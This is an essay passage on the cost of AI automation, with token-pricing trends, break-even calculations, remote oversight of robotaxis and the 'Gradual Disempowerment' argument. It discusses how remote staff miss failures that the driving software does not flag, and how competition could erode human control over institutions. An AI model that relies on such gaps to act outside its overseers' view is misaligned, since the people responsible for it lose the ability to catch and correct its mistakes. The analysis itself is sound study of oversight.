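In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of five- to ten-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a three-fold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose three- to 18-fold a year.

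AI bills can rise even when prices fall, because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply in the months before October 2026. But newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer and may attempt a task several times, and customers may upgrade to stronger versions. Suppose the price drops from $10 to $1 per million tokens. An older model that answered in 2,000 tokens cost two cents a task at the old price. A newer one that makes three attempts of 200,000 tokens each costs 60 cents at the new price, 30 times as much.

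*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found no fall in the price per completed task, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell. This is compatible with the 13-fold figure because customers who want only what a 2025 model could do can now buy it for very little, but many customers want more.

Employers differ in the same way. A port that uses cameras to read container numbers needs a fixed level of accuracy, so it keeps the whole saving when that level becomes cheaper to reach. A software company may always want a better model than its rivals have, so its spending may never fall.

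The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains depend on letting models produce longer outputs, which keeps AI expensive because customers pay for those outputs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the burden is temporary. In April 2025 one model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December another needed five million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that tests may overstate their abilities. An employer who switched to such a model might save on computing but pay people to handle more exceptions.

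These figures come from test questions rather than jobs, so none of them directly compares the cost of AI with a skilled person's wage. In one extreme case, according to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people can often solve in minutes. If a person would charge $5 a puzzle, the AI cost 600 times as much. That cost barrier would last about two and a half years if the AI's cost fell 13-fold each year, or about four years if it fell five-fold each year.

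A cost barrier may not last long where AI makes up nearly all of the cost of automating a job. It may last longer where a person still has to check the work, because Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking to fall much more slowly.

### The break-even example with cheaper AI

The machine in the original break-even example had a fixed cost of $200,000 a year and paid for itself at 1.46 million items. To see what AI could change, suppose $90,000 of the fixed cost goes to the machine and its installation, $80,000 to programming and integration, and $30,000 to certification and insurance.

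| Change | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.46 million items |
| Running cost falls from 2 cents an item to 0.2 cents | 1.29 million |
| Running cost and exceptions both fall to zero | 1.20 million |
| Programming and integration become 90% cheaper | 0.94 million |
| The whole fixed cost halves | 0.73 million |

Cutting running costs tenfold has little effect because they are already small compared with the wage of 16.7 cents an item. Even free AI that never needed help would lower the break-even volume by only 18%. Cheaper programming does more, but a plant that handles half a million items a year would still keep its workers. It would automate only if the fixed cost fell to about $68,000, which is less than the machine alone costs.

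More capable AI can lower the cost barrier much more than cheaper AI can. If the machine passes 2% of items to people instead of 20%, the break-even volume falls by two-thirds at the same computing price.

### What AI can make cheaper, and what it can't

Programming and integration are the fixed costs that AI can reduce most directly, because AI now writes a lot of software. A supplier could adapt its system to another small mine or warehouse with fewer engineers and spread the remaining development cost over more customers. Li and colleagues found that nearly all vision work would be worth automating if every firm shared one system.

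Better perception would reduce exceptions, such as a driverless mine truck mistaking a tumbleweed for a vehicle. Sensors have become cheaper too. Early self-driving cars carried laser scanners that cost about $75,000 each, and in November 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said it would sell its next model for under $200. That price reflects mass production for ordinary cars, so a scanner built to survive in a mine may cost far more.

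Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given test score. There is no obvious reason for robot arms, tyres and radio masts to improve even as fast as chips. If an Amazon stowing robot's arm, maintenance and breakages cost more than the wages it saves, cheaper computing will not make it worth buying. The cost of ground equipment, such as an airport's radio beams or a port's twistlock platforms, is even harder to avoid.

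Certification takes time as well as money. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million hours, a company needs about three million hours of testing without a failure. A hundred vehicles working 20 hours a day would take about four years to reach that total. Simulation can replace some of this testing if regulators trust it, but a major software update may mean repeating part of the work. Cheaper computing also doesn't lower the liability for a fatal collision, so AI reduces this cost only by preventing collisions.

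These slower costs also help explain why the same job may survive in one country and disappear in another. AI gets cheaper everywhere at about the same time, but a factory without digital records still has to create them. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge whether firms could realistically automate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43% of the tasks counted as automatable under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. Machinery, digital records and connected systems made automation more feasible. The ratings are a model's judgements, but in 11 of 12 countries they predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed industry scores did.

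The cost of automation therefore gives the least protection to code reviewers and others who work entirely on screens. It gives more to drivers at small mines, because someone has to equip each truck, but suppliers are already reducing the shared costs. Replacing lashers on container ships would require a new kind of robot.

### Robotaxis: fewer people per car

Robotaxi companies removed the driver in stages. At first, an employee sat behind the wheel and could brake. Companies then emptied the driver's seat and hired remote staff to help when the car's software could not handle a situation. As the software improves, each remote worker can serve more cars.

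Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control*. That is about 43 cars per person, but many would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 were moving at once, or 17 for each person on duty. Waymo keeps the actual supervision ratio confidential. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

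Most of the saving comes from removing the driver. If drivers and remote workers each cost $30 an hour, a remote worker who serves 20 cars costs $1.50 per car per hour. Doubling the ratio to 40 cars saves another 75 cents per car per hour. For 1,200 cars running day and night, that is nearly $8 million a year, or about 38 cents a ride at Waymo's February volume of 400,000 rides a week. A rule requiring twice as many remote staff would be fairly cheap, but it would improve oversight only if those people could see a failure and do something about it.

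In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give advice. The other companies gave mostly similar answers.

| Company | Where remote staff work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Advise; no remote steering, braking or acceleration |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre; no access to the brakes |
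| Motional | Nevada | Suggest or approve a path; direct the car to stop in unusual situations |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited advice, which the software can override |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Advise; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path, which the software can reject |

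Only Motional's letter describes an instruction to stop, and the car's software still carries it out. Tesla's staff can begin driving only when the car is stationary, so this power lets them move a stuck car but not stop a moving one. Aurora and May Mobility rule out remote braking, and the letters from Nuro, Waymo and Zoox don't mention a stop command.

There are good reasons to limit these powers. A worker who brakes based on a delayed picture could cause a crash, and a hacker with the same access could stop a whole fleet. Aurora says a truck can pull over by itself if nobody answers its request.

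But the limits also mean that remote staff provide little oversight. According to Waymo's letter, they do not watch the cars continuously and get involved only when the software sends a request, so they can miss any mistake it does not flag. Waymo measures their performance partly by how quickly they handle requests, which may discourage them from double-checking.

Remote staff can also cause failures. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Every company refused to say how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot compare the mistakes staff cause with the ones they prevent.

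Politicians have focused on where the staff work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) urged the Transportation Department to investigate the use of foreign-based staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Markey's concerns about safety, security and privacy. Distance seems a minor problem, because a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to reach Waymo's overseas staff and 150 to reach those in the United States, while an answer takes seconds. Unfamiliarity with American roads is a more reasonable worry, since the overseas staff need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one.

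The most effective oversight in 2026 came from outside the company. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. One car also tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). More remote staff might not have helped, because a car that does not recognise a closed lane would not send them a request.

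Less oversight of each car does not necessarily make the roads more dangerous. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have had. Those are the company's own figures, and an average can hide a serious weakness in one setting, such as roadworks. But human drivers also make mistakes that nobody else in the car can correct.

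### Do institutions serve people because they need workers?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that losing work could cost people influence over much more than machines. They say governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. As AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears. People also become less able to steer institutions, because people without wages have less to spend and workers whom nobody needs can't usefully strike.

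Competition can lead people to lose control even if no AI rebels. Companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than those that do not, and may go out of business. Companies enriched by AI can then lobby for laws that suit them, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens.

The argument suggests that workers can have influence through bargaining power, which the five conditions for oversight leave out. Dockworkers can't see most errors in a port's software, but their 2024 strike won them a large pay rise because the ports needed them. Workers can therefore have bargaining power even when their job gives them no way to catch a failure.

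One objection is that pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depend on younger workers, so no country has tested what happens when almost nobody's work is needed. Norway is a partial test, since its government gets a large income from oil rather than wages. It has remained democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

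People could also own the AI companies or share their profits through taxes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable, but think they could still lose their say in how the economy develops. If AI systems follow their owners' wishes, the danger is that a few owners hold most of the power, and if they don't, even owning the company may not give a person control.

Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note, despite repeated waves of automation. That is somewhat reassuring, but earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to do others, and AI may eventually do the new tasks as well.

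Competition is a weaker threat where every company must follow the same rule. No airline loses passengers to a rival with cheaper one-pilot flights, because the law requires all airlines to carry two pilots. The argument about competition is more convincing in markets without such a rule, or where companies can move to a country that lacks one.

### What could keep people when cost no longer does

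Staffing laws have the best record, but they tend to last only while regulators doubt the machine. The two-pilot rule has held, and California's freeway ban has put people back behind the wheel for testing. However, the American rule that large aircraft must carry a flight engineer lasted only from 1948 to 1965, and California issued its first permit to deploy autonomous vehicles in 2020, according to Nuro's letter. A law may also keep a job but let someone do it from elsewhere. The new shipping code requires a ship to have a captain but allows the captain to work ashore if nobody is on board.

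Union contracts can protect jobs even when the technology works and costs nothing extra, as United's did for the third crew member in its 737s until 1981. But contracts expire. The American dock contract runs until 2030, and the union will have less power to renew it if ports have learned to manage with fewer workers. A contract's wording can also fail to protect jobs, as the court ruling on remote cranes in Fremantle shows.

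Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but doing so may not require employing people. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. The risk of such consequences can persuade a company to put a driver back in the car, but it can also persuade the company to buy better sensors, avoid freeways or leave the business.

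Insurers could require a person where the law does not. Some insist that an inexperienced owner of a small jet fly with a second pilot, even if the aircraft is certified for a single pilot. But insurers base their terms on accident records. If covering injuries cost $5,000 a year for a taxi with a driver, and Waymo's 82% figure were right, covering them for a driverless taxi should cost about $900. Insurance would then be another reason to remove the driver. It is more likely to preserve jobs where accidents are expensive and too rare to give insurers much data.

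Customer demand has protected people least in these cases. A shopper can't tell whether a person or a robot packed a parcel, and has no reason to pay more for one packed by hand. Waymo's passengers can see that the driver's seat is empty, yet the company still provides more than half a million rides a week. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that people expect such cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Those who hold that view most strongly may not use robotaxis, leaving the companies with customers who don't mind.
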